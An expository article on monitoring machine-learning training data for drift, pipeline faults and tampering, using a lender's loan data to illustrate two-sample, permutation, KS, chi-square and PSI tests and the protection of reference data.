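# Monitoring training data for drift and tampering with statistical tests on single variables and on their joint distribution

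## What can change in a training set, and what a statistical test can say about it

A training set is the collection of examples used to fit a model. Organisations that keep a model in use for years usually extend or rebuild the training set as new examples arrive, then refit the model. The new rows may differ from the old ones because the world has changed, because the software that gathers the data has failed, or because someone has altered them. Monitoring training data means comparing each new delivery with data the organisation has already accepted and deciding whether any difference is harmless. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that training data deserve the same care as the algorithm, since errors in the input can cancel any gain in speed or accuracy.

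### From source records to stored rows

A pipeline, the chain of programs that produces a training set, reads records from several source tables and joins them by matching records that share an identifier, such as a customer number. It then transforms the result into variables that a model can use, attaches a label (the outcome the model is to predict), and stores a snapshot, a fixed copy used for training. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate the process that generates the facts about a population from the process that turns those facts into recorded values. A change in either process can change the recorded values.

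Suppose a lender adds a batch of 10,000 loan applications to its training set every week. A batch is the set of rows that enter in one period or from one delivery. Each row holds the applicant's income, debt, age and employment status, the branch, and a label for whether the borrower repaid. The lender compares the batch with 10,000 rows of reference data, which are earlier rows it has checked and accepted. Defaults become known only months after the lending decision, so the label arrives much later than the other five variables and usually from another source table. All figures for this lender are illustrative.

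### Joint distribution, marginals and dependence

The joint distribution of the lender's data is how often each combination of values of all six variables occurs. A marginal distribution is how often each value of one variable occurs, ignoring the others. The marginals do not determine the joint distribution, as two of the variables are enough to show:

| Employment status | Repaid, reference | Repaid, batch | Not repaid, reference | Not repaid, batch | Row total, both sets |
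|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 7,400 | 7,200 | 600 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Not employed | 1,600 | 1,800 | 400 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Column total | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The reference data and the batch each contain 8,000 employed borrowers and 9,000 repaid loans, so a check on either variable alone finds no difference. But in the reference data, 7.5% of employed borrowers and 20% of the others failed to repay, while in the batch 10% of each group did. A model trained only on the batch would learn no relationship between employment and repayment. Some pipeline faults produce this kind of change.

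The two sets differ in their dependence, the part of the joint distribution that the marginals don't determine. *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (Geenens, 2023) defines dependence as the information necessary and sufficient to identify the joint distribution once the marginals are known. In a two-by-two table, this information is a single number, because the four cell shares add up to one, which leaves three free, and the two marginals fix two of those. The odds ratio expresses that number. It is (7,400 × 400) / (600 × 1,600), or about 3.1, in the reference data, and exactly 1 in the batch, where the variables are independent.

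The more familiar correlation coefficient is a poorer guide. Geenens points out that its possible range in such a table depends on the marginals, and that it can be zero even when one variable determines the other exactly, as when one is normally distributed around zero and the other is its square. Stable correlations are therefore weaker evidence than stable dependence. The lender's six variables also form fifteen pairs, and three or more variables can have patterns that don't appear in any pair.

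### Drift, pipeline faults and tampering

Suppose that the number of applicants recorded as not employed rises from 2,000 to 3,000 in a batch. One explanation is drift, a change in the data that reflects a real change in the population: a large employer near several branches has closed. (Much of the literature uses the word more widely. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, note that most definitions of "concept drift" cover any change in the joint distribution.)

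The same rise could come from a pipeline fault, an unintended change in how the lender collects, joins, transforms or stores its data. For example, the format of customer numbers in the payroll table might change, causing the join to fail for 1,000 employed applicants, and a later step might fill in their missing values with "not employed".

A change in the data could also come from tampering, the deliberate alteration of training data. For example, an employee could pick 1,000 loans that employed borrowers repaid and change the status on each to "not employed", so that the retrained model will predict that unemployed applicants will repay and approve accomplices who have no job. Tampering that aims to change the trained model is called poisoning.

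All three changes produce the same marginal distribution for employment status, but the joint distribution separates them somewhat better. The employee's edits lower the default rate among applicants recorded as not employed from 20% in the reference table to 13% (400 of 3,000). A join that fails at random lowers it to about 16%, because the misrecorded applicants default at the 7.5% rate of the employed. Genuine drift leaves the rate at 20% if the newly unemployed behave like those already out of work. But if the closing factory made generous redundancy payments and all 1,000 newly unemployed applicants repaid, genuine drift would produce exactly the same 13% as the employee's edits. In simulated data, Barboza and colleagues found that changes with different causes left different patterns, but they also warn that such changes may be indistinguishable in the joint distribution.

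The lender needs to know the cause because after drift it may want to retrain on the new rows, whereas after a fault it should repair the join and rebuild them. Leest and colleagues measured the effect of assuming the wrong cause, using a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. They used two methods to estimate the model's current F1-score, a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1, without current labels. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed; optimal transport, as they applied it, assumes that only the recorded values have. When users really did become less active, the first method missed the true score by 0.01 and the second by 0.41. When a simulated join failure set the activity of half the users to zero, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. Assuming that performance had not changed gave errors of 0.12 in the first case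 and 0.09 in the second, so in both cases assuming the wrong cause gave a larger error than ignoring the shift.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) states that corrupted data does not change the relation the model should learn, so adapting to the corruption is "an error rather than a repair". On the data stream chosen to test the paper's policy against corruption, the policy reverted to earlier models but scored below policies that simply retrained.

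### What the security agencies recommend

An organisation cannot tell what caused the values in a table from the values alone, so it also needs records of where they came from. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, together with the cyber security agencies of the UK, Australia and New Zealand, published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on both record-keeping and statistical checks. The agencies advise organisations to track provenance, meaning the origin of data and their path through the system, in a signed ledger to which entries can only be added. They recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file is altered, and digital signatures on the original data and every revision. They also advise organisations to run anomaly detection before training to find and remove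 suspicious rows, and to use "meaningful statistical methods" to compare the distributions of training and test data, but they do not specify which methods.

Hashes and comparisons of distributions detect different failures. A matching hash is strong evidence that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but it doesn't show that the contents were correct then. A snapshot with errors from the lender's broken join would still match its hash.

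The agencies define data drift as a change in the input data of an operational AI system. They count a switch of units from miles to kilometres as one cause, although under the narrower definition that is a pipeline fault. They also offer a rule of thumb for telling drift from attack by how abrupt the change is. Data for training and retraining need somewhat different monitoring. The rows usually have labels, so the organisation can test how the label depends on the other variables, and it can hold back a batch until it has run the test. A mistake in the data lasts longer, though, because the model learns from it, and correcting the source table afterwards does not correct the model.

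### The logic of a two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of rows could have come from the same distribution. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes drift detection for deployed models in these terms, and the same mathematics applies to training data.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the reference data and the batch come from the same distribution. The analyst then chooses a test statistic, a number that grows as the two sets become more different, such as the absolute difference between their shares of applicants who are not employed. Two sets of 10,000 rows will differ a little by chance even if the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the share is 20.0% in the reference data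 and 21.2% in the batch, the p-value is about 0.04.

The lender raises an alarm when a p-value falls below a cut-off fixed in advance, say 0.05. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) gives the standard definitions of two rates that describe how such a test performs. The false alarm rate is how often an alarm occurs when nothing has changed, and a cut-off of 0.05 holds it to about one unchanged batch in twenty. Power is how often an alarm occurs when there is a change of a given size. For the lender's employment variable, if nothing has changed, the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.57 percentage points, so an alarm occurs when the gap exceeds about 1.96 × 0.57 = 1.1 points. A true rise of two points triggers an alarm about 93% of the time. A true rise of half a point, or 50 applicants in the batch, triggers one only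 about 14% of the time.

That last figure is why "not significant" does not mean "unchanged". Suppose the batch is at 20.6%. The p-value is about 0.29, so the test raises no alarm, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 1.7. The lender cannot rule out 170 extra applicants without a job. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a large p-value shows only that the data are not unusual under the hypothesis, and that the same data would not be unusual under many other hypotheses. Trained researchers routinely make this mistake. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* reports that about 81% of the articles that discussed a nonsignificant effect, in ten journals across three separate years, may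 have interpreted it as no effect.

Small p-values also need careful interpretation. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including assumptions about how the rows were collected, and that one cannot tell from a small p-value which assumption failed.

### The permutation test

For a difference between two shares, a textbook formula gives the p-value. For many other statistics, above all those that compare whole joint distributions, no convenient formula exists. The permutation test replaces the formula with shuffling. For the batch at 21.2% it runs as follows:

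1. Compute the statistic on the real reference data and the real batch: 1.2 points.
2. Pool the 20,000 rows, 4,120 of which describe applicants who are not employed, and ignore which set each row came from.
3. Deal 10,000 rows at random into a mock reference set and the rest into a mock batch, keeping each row whole.
4. Compute the same statistic on the mock pair.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 m times, say 999, and count the mock values at least as large as the real one. Call the count b.
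6. Compute p = (b + 1) / (m + 1). If b is 37, p = 38 / 1,000 = 0.038.

If both sets come from one distribution, the names "reference" and "batch" are arbitrary, and the real division of the rows should look like any other. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace this idea to R. A. Fisher, who in 1935 assumed the tester would go through every possible division. They trace the use of a random subset of divisions to Meyer Dwass in 1957. The lender must sample because the number of ways to split 20,000 rows into equal halves has more than 6,000 digits.

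The 1s added in step 6 count the real division as one of the possible divisions. Without them, the test raises too many false alarms, as Phipson and Smyth show. If nothing has changed, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. An analyst who uses b/m with 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05 therefore raises a false alarm whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. Using b/m can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which is significant at any cut-off. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each, around 30 would have a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect. A lender that tests many variables every week runs the same risk on a smaller scale. With 999 shuffles, the corrected formula can't give a p-value below 0.001, so a stricter cut-off requires more shuffles.

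Some analysts compute a threshold instead of a p-value. In its experiments, *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics* (2025) shuffled the labels 300 times and rejected the null hypothesis when the statistic from the real labels exceeded the 95th percentile of those from the shuffled labels.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, for any statistic chosen before seeing the data, the chance of the method giving a p-value at or below a cut-off is no greater than the cut-off when the null hypothesis holds. Their examples include the difference in means and the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Because the shuffle moves whole rows, it keeps each applicant's income, debt and repayment together, so the same six steps also work with a distance between joint distributions. The choice of statistic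 does affect the test's power. For example, a test on the difference in the share of applicants without a job will never detect the change in the two-by-two table above, however many shuffles the lender runs.

The proof requires only that the rows be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Loan data can easily violate this condition. Couples who apply together produce two rows in the same week, with the same branch and similar debts. Shuffling single rows splits up the couples, which makes the mock sets more alike than two real weeks would be, so the test raises more false alarms. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) reports this effect in a permutation test that biologists use to compare groups of samples. When samples came in related blocks and the variable of interest was constant within each block,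 ordinary shuffling produced too many false positives, and shuffling whole blocks removed the excess. The lender can likewise shuffle households instead of rows.

The lender cannot, however, confirm from the data that no other grouping remains. An analyst can test for particular kinds of order among the rows, but *DOMIC* (2026) proves that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single data set, so passing such a test "carries no positive content". The lender has to rely on how it collected the rows to know which ones belong together.

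## Choosing the reference data and preparing each batch

Before running a two-sample test, the lender should remove the faults it can find without statistics. It then has to choose two sets of rows that would look alike if nothing had changed, which takes more care than drawing 10,000 rows from each dataset.

### Rule checks

A rule check compares a batch with fixed requirements rather than with other data. The lender might require that all six variables are present, that age is a whole number between 18 and 100, that employment status takes one of two values, that no loan number occurs twice, and that the batch has roughly 10,000 rows. A schema is a machine-readable list of such requirements.

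Google's TensorFlow Data Validation is the open-source version of the system that Eric Breck and colleagues described in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019). It computes summary statistics for a data set, uses them to propose a schema, and reports where later data violate it. The schema records each variable's type, its permitted values and the share of rows in which it must be present. In an example from TensorFlow, a payment-type column contains the unlisted value "Prcard" in under 1% of entries, and an engineer must either add the value to the schema or repair the data. The schema can also require a column in one setting and not in another, so the lender can apply one set of requirements when a batch arrives and a stricter set once the repayment labels follow.

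*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) presented Deequ, an Amazon library that applies unit tests to data. Unit tests are small automatic checks that programmers run on code. An engineer writes a constraint, and Deequ selects and computes the metric it needs, then applies the condition. In the paper's example, a rule that a priority column may hold only "hi" or "lo" fails with the value 0.833, the share of rows that comply. A failure can count as a warning or an error. The same example gives a warning when the number of new rows is more than three standard deviations from its past mean, and an error when it is more than four.

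The lender should handle missing-value codes and duplicates at this stage because they distort the later tests. Suppose a source system records unknown incomes as 999,999. If 200 of the 10,000 rows contain that code and the rest average 40,000, the mean income appears to be about 59,200. The lender should convert such codes to missing values.

Duplicates are harder to notice. If a delivery consists of 5,000 rows sent twice, the row count is still the expected 10,000, but a test that treats them as 10,000 independent rows underestimates how much the batch varies by chance. In a test on the share of applicants who are not employed, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 11%. Deequ's distinctness metric, the number of different values in a column divided by the number of rows, would be 0.5 for the loan number instead of 1.

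Someone also has to choose the limits. For a column with gaps, Deequ can estimate a confidence interval for the share of filled-in values and suggest its lower end as the minimum. This limit is stricter than it looks. If the debt column is filled in for 97% of the 10,000 reference rows, the lower end of a 95% interval is 96.7%. The next batch varies by chance as much as the reference did, so a batch from an unchanged source has about an 8% chance of falling below the limit.

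In *PrismaDV*, Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) argue that automatically suggested rules are often too strict or too general. In their invented example of a booking company, the suggested rules reject a rare but harmless country code and accept a completed booking with no email address, which crashes the program that sends discounts. Their system uses a language model to read the code that will process the data and derive rules from what that code assumes. On a benchmark of 60 tasks across five data sets, it beat strong baselines by more than 26 points of F1-score at detecting which data errors would affect a task. The system in a later demonstration, *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), writes rules for Deequ and for Great Expectations, another widely used open-source tool. It discards any rule that the sample data fail, including rules that correctly detect a fault already in the sample.

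Deequ now also underlies a managed service, AWS Glue Data Quality. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the service can derive limits from past runs, for example by requiring more rows than the average of the last ten, and since July 2026 it can compute each column's frequency distribution. TensorFlow Data Validation has changed less. In March 2026, the newest release on piwheels' *tensorflow-data-validation* page was from June 2025. Great Expectations (2026) announced in May that the credit-scoring company FICO was acquiring its hosted product and that the software company Fivetran would take over the open-source project.

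Rules alone miss many data errors. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, report that the pipelines they studied at a large technology company had many data corruptions despite having schema checks. The lender's broken join would also pass such checks, because "not employed" is a permitted value, the column is complete and the row count is correct.

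### New rows or the whole training set

Once a batch passes the rules, the lender can compare the reference data with the whole updated training set or with the new rows alone. Suppose the training set has 1,000,000 rows including the new batch, and the share of applicants who are not employed jumps from 20% in the old rows to 40% in the batch. The share in the whole training set is then

(990,000 × 0.20 + 10,000 × 0.40) / 1,000,000 = 0.202.

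A shift of 0.20 in the batch becomes a shift of only 0.002 in the updated training set, because the batch makes up one hundredth of the total. A test that compares the reference data with 10,000 rows drawn from the updated set would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than if nothing had changed. A test on the batch itself would almost always detect the change.

Using all the rows does not solve the problem. The old and new snapshots share 990,000 rows, so they are not independent samples and the usual p-value formula does not apply. Any fixed limit on the size of a shift also becomes a hundred times less sensitive. TensorFlow's example sets a limit of 0.01 on the largest change in any category's share. The shift of 0.2 in the batch exceeds that limit, but the shift in the training set is only 0.002.

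Whole snapshots are useful for finding changes to old rows, which software that reads only new rows can miss. To update the completeness of a growing data set, for example, Deequ stores the number of filled-in values and the number of rows, then adds the counts from the new rows. Schelter and colleagues restrict this method to data sets that only grow. If someone deletes values from last year's rows, the stored counts stay the same. The lender can find such edits without a statistical test by matching the rows of two snapshots on loan number and listing every value that differs, apart from repayment labels that arrived between the snapshots.

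### Matching the reference to the batch

Leest and colleagues use as a reference either held-out test data or data from an earlier period when the model performed acceptably. They add that a difference between the reference and a new batch indicates a change in the population only if the pipeline produced both in a comparable way. The lender should therefore select and process both samples by the same rule, drawing rows at random from each but keeping each household's rows together.

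Repayment labels can break this condition. If the reference loans have had two years to default and the batch loans only six months, the batch will show fewer defaults even if the borrowers are identical. Counting only defaults in each loan's first six months removes this difference.

Scaling can cause the opposite problem by hiding a real change. Many pipelines standardise a numerical variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the pipeline recalculates these two numbers for each batch, every batch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scaled values don't show a switch from monthly to annual income. The lender should take both numbers from older data, or test the values before scaling. TensorFlow's own pipeline runs the validation tool both before and after the transformation step.

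Regular patterns in the data can also cause false alarms. Shankar and colleagues trace many false alarms to patterns such as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Comparing new data with yesterday's data, or with all earlier data pooled together, ignores these patterns. They summarise each day separately and compare the new day with several earlier ones. The lender's batches are weekly, so they are more likely to vary with the time of year. If students raise the share of applicants without a job from 20% to 26% every September, every September batch will fail against a year-round reference. Using rows from earlier Septembers as the reference avoids that alarm, but those rows are at least a year old, so the comparison will also pick up any drift since then.

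A change in the mix of sources can look like a change in the applicants. Suppose 10% of applicants at city branches and 40% at rural branches are not employed. If rural branches go from supplying a third of the rows to supplying half, the overall share rises from 20% to 25%, even though the share at each branch stays the same. Comparing each branch with its own past removes this effect, and a separate comparison of how many rows each branch supplies, as a share of the total, detects the new mix.

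Comparing by branch also reduces how much the rest of the batch dilutes a shift at one branch. A shift of 0.20 at a branch that supplies 500 rows moves the whole batch by 0.01, just under the 0.011 needed to trigger an alarm in the lender's test. TensorFlow Data Validation can compute separate statistics for each value of a variable, or for each combination of two variables' values. The drawback is that this requires more tests, each on fewer rows.

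The lender should leave identifiers and exact timestamps out of the tests. New loan numbers are all higher than old ones, so any method that uses them can separate the two sets perfectly, even if the applicants have not changed. TensorFlow's documentation lists row numbers and dates stored as text among the common bugs in a model's variables, which can be recognised by their many unique values. A timestamp can still supply a useful variable, such as the day of the week.

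Rare categories add noise, so the lender might merge all branches with fewer than 50 rows into "other". It should choose which branches to merge using older rows that belong to neither sample. If it used the reference, some branches would reach 50 rows only by luck, and their counts would tend to fall in the next batch. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for a drift-testing library, recommends fitting any preparation step on separate data, because a step fitted to the reference can make the test too sensitive. Merging also hides changes among the merged branches, so the rule checks should report any new branch code before the lender merges it into "other".

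The lender should keep the columns it excludes from the test attached to their rows. It should also record each row's source, the time it entered the data set and the version of the code that processed it, because it usually cannot reconstruct these details later. Shankar and colleagues describe a similar pipeline, which logs every row with a timestamp and the version of the model that handled it. If the lender later finds that a shift occurs only in rows processed after Wednesday's software release, it can check that release first.

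### Turning text and images into variables

Most two-sample tests need a manageable number of numerical or categorical variables. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels already has 40,000 values, as Seldon points out, and raw text is not numerical at all. Suppose the lender also collects a letter explaining the purpose of each loan and a photograph of a payslip. It can represent them in several ways:

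| Representation | Changes it can reveal | Information it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Length or image size | Truncated letters, empty files | All content |
| Language | A new group of applicants, garbled text | Everything except the language |
| Source domain (the website or system of origin) | A new or missing supplier | Changes within one supplier's data |
| Token frequencies (counts of words or word fragments) | New topics, copied template text | Word order |
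| Label rates | A different balance of categories | The content, and which item has which label |
| Classifier outputs | Movement between categories the classifier can recognise | Differences that do not affect its output |
| Classifier uncertainty | More items that are hard to classify | The predicted category |
| Embeddings | Broad changes in meaning or appearance | Features the embedding model did not learn |

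These losses matter in practice. "The bank misled the customer" and "the customer misled the bank" have the same token frequencies. If someone swaps the labels of 500 genuine and 500 forged payslips, the label rates don't change.

Monitoring classifier uncertainty is particularly useful for images because a change in lighting causes no alarm unless it makes the classifier less certain. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a library for evaluating image data, recommends measuring uncertainty by entropy, a number that is low when the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one category. But the method also misses images that the classifier confidently gets wrong, since a payslip rated 90% likely to be genuine has the same entropy as one rated 90% likely to be forged.

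An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an item. Items that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Seldon recommends embeddings for text because raw strings do not represent meaning. It also warns that the test then examines the embeddings rather than the text itself, and that everything about the embedding model's training affects which changes the test can detect. In one of Seldon's examples, the language model BERT turns each film review into 768 numbers. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the end of a long letter may have no effect on its embedding unless the lender splits the letter up. Changing the embedding model can shift every item's embedding, so the lender must then recompute the reference embeddings.

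Since these representations lose different information, the lender can test a few easily computed variables, such as length and language, alongside the embeddings. TensorFlow Data Validation computes additional statistics for text and images only if the user turns them on.

### Protecting the reference data

Someone who can edit the reference data can make a tampered batch look normal. When the lender accepts a reference set, it should store a fixed snapshot, compute its hash and sign the hash with a private key that is unavailable to anyone who can edit the data. Before every comparison, it should verify the signature and recompute the hash. An unsigned hash stored beside the file gives little protection, because whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too. The lender can record the signed hash in the signed, append-only ledger that the security agencies recommend for provenance.

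The schema, the sampling code, the category groups, the embedding model and the alarm limits need the same protection. Raising a limit from 0.01 to 0.10 can suppress an alarm as effectively as altering the data.

A signature does not help if the reference was already contaminated when the lender signed it. Suppose a fraction a of the reference rows and a fraction b of the batch rows come from the same tampered distribution, and the rest from the same clean one. For any category, the expected difference in share between the batch and the reference is then (b − a) times the difference in share between the tampered and clean distributions. If a and b are equal, the expected difference is zero, and no two-sample test can detect the tampering, however many rows it uses.

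For example, the employee who changes 1,000 repaid loans to "not employed" might have done so in the reference and in every batch since. The reference and each batch would then contain 3,000 applicants recorded as not employed. If the employee stopped, the next batch would contain only 2,000, and the test would flag the first clean batch.

Contamination also affects the rules. For a column with few distinct values, Deequ suggests permitting whatever values occur in the sample, including false ones.

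The lender therefore needs to check the reference against evidence from outside the pipeline, such as original payslips and bank records. If 1,000 of the 10,000 reference rows are false, checking 30 random rows gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 10 are false, the lender would have to check about 2,600 rows for a 95% chance. A small audit can therefore rule out widespread contamination, but not a handful of altered rows.

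If the audit finds contamination, earlier "no change" results against that reference no longer show that the batches were sound. The lender has to rebuild the reference from records it can verify, retest every batch it accepted using the old reference, and retrain any model that used the altered rows. It can do this only if it has kept the original batches and the record of how it processed them.

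## Testing one variable at a time

Once the lender has two comparable samples, it can test each variable separately. These tests compare marginal distributions, so they miss changes in how variables depend on each other, but they take little compute, and each alarm points to a specific variable. The choice of statistic depends mainly on whether the variable is numerical or categorical. Each statistic has its own scale, so 0.1 can be very large for one and ordinary for another.

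### Income in the wrong units

Suppose a branch that supplies 20% of the batch starts to report monthly instead of yearly income. The figures are still positive numbers of a plausible size, so they may pass the rule checks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test can detect the error by comparing cumulative distributions. If F(x) is the share of reference rows with an income of at most x, and G(x) is the same share in the batch, the KS distance is the largest gap between them:

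D = max |F(x) − G(x)| over all x.

To calculate D, the lender sorts all 20,000 incomes together, updates both shares at each income from lowest to highest, and records the largest gap between them. A monthly figure is at most x when the yearly income is at most 12x, so in this batch G(x) = 0.8F(x) + 0.2F(12x), apart from sampling noise. The gap is 0.2 × (F(12x) − F(x)), which cannot exceed 0.20. The gap reaches 0.20 if all yearly incomes lie between 12,000 and 144,000, because every monthly figure is then below every yearly one.

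To judge that value, the lender needs to know how large D becomes by chance. For a continuous variable and large samples of n and m rows, the probability that D exceeds d when nothing has changed is about 2 exp(−2d²nm / (n + m)). Setting this to 0.05 gives a threshold of

1.358 × √(1/n + 1/m) = 1.358 × √(2/10,000) = 0.019.

The faulty branch therefore raises D to about ten times the threshold. The same threshold works for any continuous variable, whatever the shape of its distribution. D also stays the same if the lender replaces every income with its logarithm.

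The formula is less accurate for variables with many tied values, such as age in whole years. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) points out that for discrete data the distribution of D depends on the probability of each value. The continuous formula then gives fewer false alarms than intended and loses some power. The permutation test avoids this problem.

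The KS test is also weak in the tails. If the faulty branch supplied only 1% of the rows, D would be about 0.01 before noise, and the test would raise an alarm only about 17% of the time, even though the batch would contain 100 incomes below 12,000 and the reference would contain none. This happens because the KS threshold is the same at every income, while chance produces much larger gaps near the median than near the ends. The Anderson–Darling test, which adds up squared gaps and gives more weight to those in the tails, would detect this fault more often than not.

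### How far the values moved

D depends only on the order of the values. If the branch reported yearly income in cents, D would again be 0.20, although the error would be far larger. The Wasserstein distance measures how far values have moved. It is the area between the two cumulative distributions:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx.

For samples of equal size, the lender can compute W by sorting each sample, pairing incomes of the same rank, and averaging the absolute differences. If the mean yearly income is 40,000, the monthly figures give W = 0.2 × (40,000 − 3,333), or about 7,300. Reporting in cents gives W = 0.2 × (4,000,000 − 40,000) = 792,000.

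W is in the units of the variable, which makes it easy to interpret but hard to compare between variables. Dividing it by the reference standard deviation makes comparison easier. The size of chance differences depends on the distribution, so there is no general threshold and the lender should again use a permutation test. For example, if incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, W between two samples of 10,000 incomes from the same distribution is typically a few hundred.

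Extreme values can dominate W. A single income mistyped as 100 million adds about 10,000 to W, more than the whole effect of the monthly figures. Many small changes may have almost no effect. Suppose 300 applicants with incomes of 29,500 state 30,500 to get past a lending limit of 30,000. W is then 300 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 30, well within the noise. The KS test would usually detect this change because the gap between the cumulative distributions at 30,000 is 0.03, so the two statistics complement each other on numerical variables.

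### Categories and missing values

Employment status, branch and repayment have no natural scale, so the lender compares counts. The chi-square test places the counts in a table with one row per sample and one column per category. The expected count E for each cell is the number the sample would contain if both samples had the same shares as the pooled data. With O for the observed count, the statistic is

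X² = Σ (O − E)² / E, summed over all cells.

The same test works for missing values if the lender treats "missing" and "present" as two categories. Suppose the missing rate for debt rises from 2% to 3%, or from 200 rows to 300. The expected counts in each sample are 250 missing and 9,750 present, so

X² = 2 × 50²/250 + 2 × 50²/9,750 = 20.5.

If nothing has changed, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of categories minus one. With one degree of freedom, the 5% threshold is 3.84, and a value of 20.5 has a p-value of about 6 in a million. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) lists thresholds of 9.49 for five categories, 16.92 for ten and 30.14 for twenty. The approximation requires an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. The lender can merge rarer categories or use a permutation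 test.

The lender should count missing values before the pipeline fills them in. If the pipeline replaces missing debts with the median, the rise from 2% to 3% adds only 100 rows at the median. That moves D by about 0.005, too little for the KS test to detect reliably. The lender should also test the values that remain, because the kinds of applicants who leave the field blank can change even when the missing rate stays constant.

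A test across many categories can miss a change in one of them. Suppose each of 50 branches normally supplies 200 rows, and one branch starts to supply 260. A test of that branch against all the others would detect the rise about 80% of the time. A single chi-square test on all 50 branches would detect it only about 20% of the time, because chance variation in the other 49 raises the threshold for the chi-square statistic to 66. The chi-square test also ignores the order of the categories. This is appropriate for branches, but it wastes information when the categories are ordered, as income bands are.

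### The population stability index

Banks commonly monitor credit models with the population stability index (PSI), which compares shares across bins. If p is a bin's share of the reference and q is its share of the batch,

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p), summed over all bins.

Every term is positive or zero, because q − p and ln(q / p) always have the same sign. For a numerical variable, Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes the usual method, which is to divide the reference data into about ten bins with equal numbers of values, then count how many of the new values fall into each. Tied values go into the same bin, so the bins may be unequal.

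Practitioners usually read a PSI below 0.10 as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as a reason to act. Potgieter and colleagues trace the index's name and these cut-offs to E. M. Lewis's 1994 textbook on credit scoring. Lewis used the cut-offs in an example about credit score distributions, without stating a statistical hypothesis or linking them to sample size. Lewis also popularised their use as thresholds, although the numbers vary, and Minitab's documentation gives 0.1 and 0.2. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that the benchmarks make no reference to false alarm rates or power.

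The lender's examples show how lenient the cut-offs can be. If the share of applicants who are not employed rises from 20% to 30%, then

PSI = 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) + (−0.10) × ln(0.70/0.80) = 0.054,

which counts as "little change", although X² is about 267. In the example of monthly incomes, all 2,000 faulty values fall into the lowest of ten bins. Its share rises from 10% to 28%, each other bin falls to 8%, and the PSI is 0.23. An error that corrupts a fifth of the incomes is thus only a "moderate change". A branch could report about 12% of all incomes in the wrong units without pushing the PSI above 0.10.

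### The null distribution of the PSI

A better threshold follows from a short derivation. When q is close to p, ln(q / p) is approximately (q − p) / p, so

PSI ≈ Σ (q − p)² / p.

The chi-square statistic for the same bins is approximately

X² ≈ [nm / (n + m)] × Σ (q − p)² / p.

Since (n + m) / nm equals 1/n + 1/m, it follows that

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × X².

When the distribution has not changed, the PSI behaves like (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo established this result. Ba uses it to show that a calibrated PSI test and a standard test on counts are equivalent in large samples under the null hypothesis.

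With ten bins, the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution is 16.92. The 5% threshold for the PSI is then 16.92 × 2/10,000 = 0.0034 with 10,000 rows on each side, and 16.92 × 2/200 = 0.17 with 200. The customary cut-off of 0.1 is about thirty times the threshold for the lender's full batch. For a branch with 200 rows, the same cut-off corresponds to a chi-square value of 10, which an unchanged branch exceeds about 35% of the time. The cut-off is lax in one case and raises frequent false alarms in the other. (A shift above 0.0034 may still be too small to matter, which is a separate decision.)

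The formula needs both 1/n and 1/m because both samples are noisy. Leaving out 1/n treats the reference shares as exact, which Ba calculates can raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31% with five bins and samples of equal size. The shorter formula is suitable only when the reference is much larger than the batch or the analyst has good reason to treat its shares as fixed.

### Bins and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

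Binning loses information. *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* (Tom, 2022) criticises the PSI for treating numerical bins as unordered categories and for depending on their number and boundaries. If 500 applicants move from the lowest income bin to the next, the PSI is the same as if they had moved to the highest. Movements within a bin don't affect it. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends testing both the grouped values that a credit model uses and the original values, which may start to shift while the groups are still stable.

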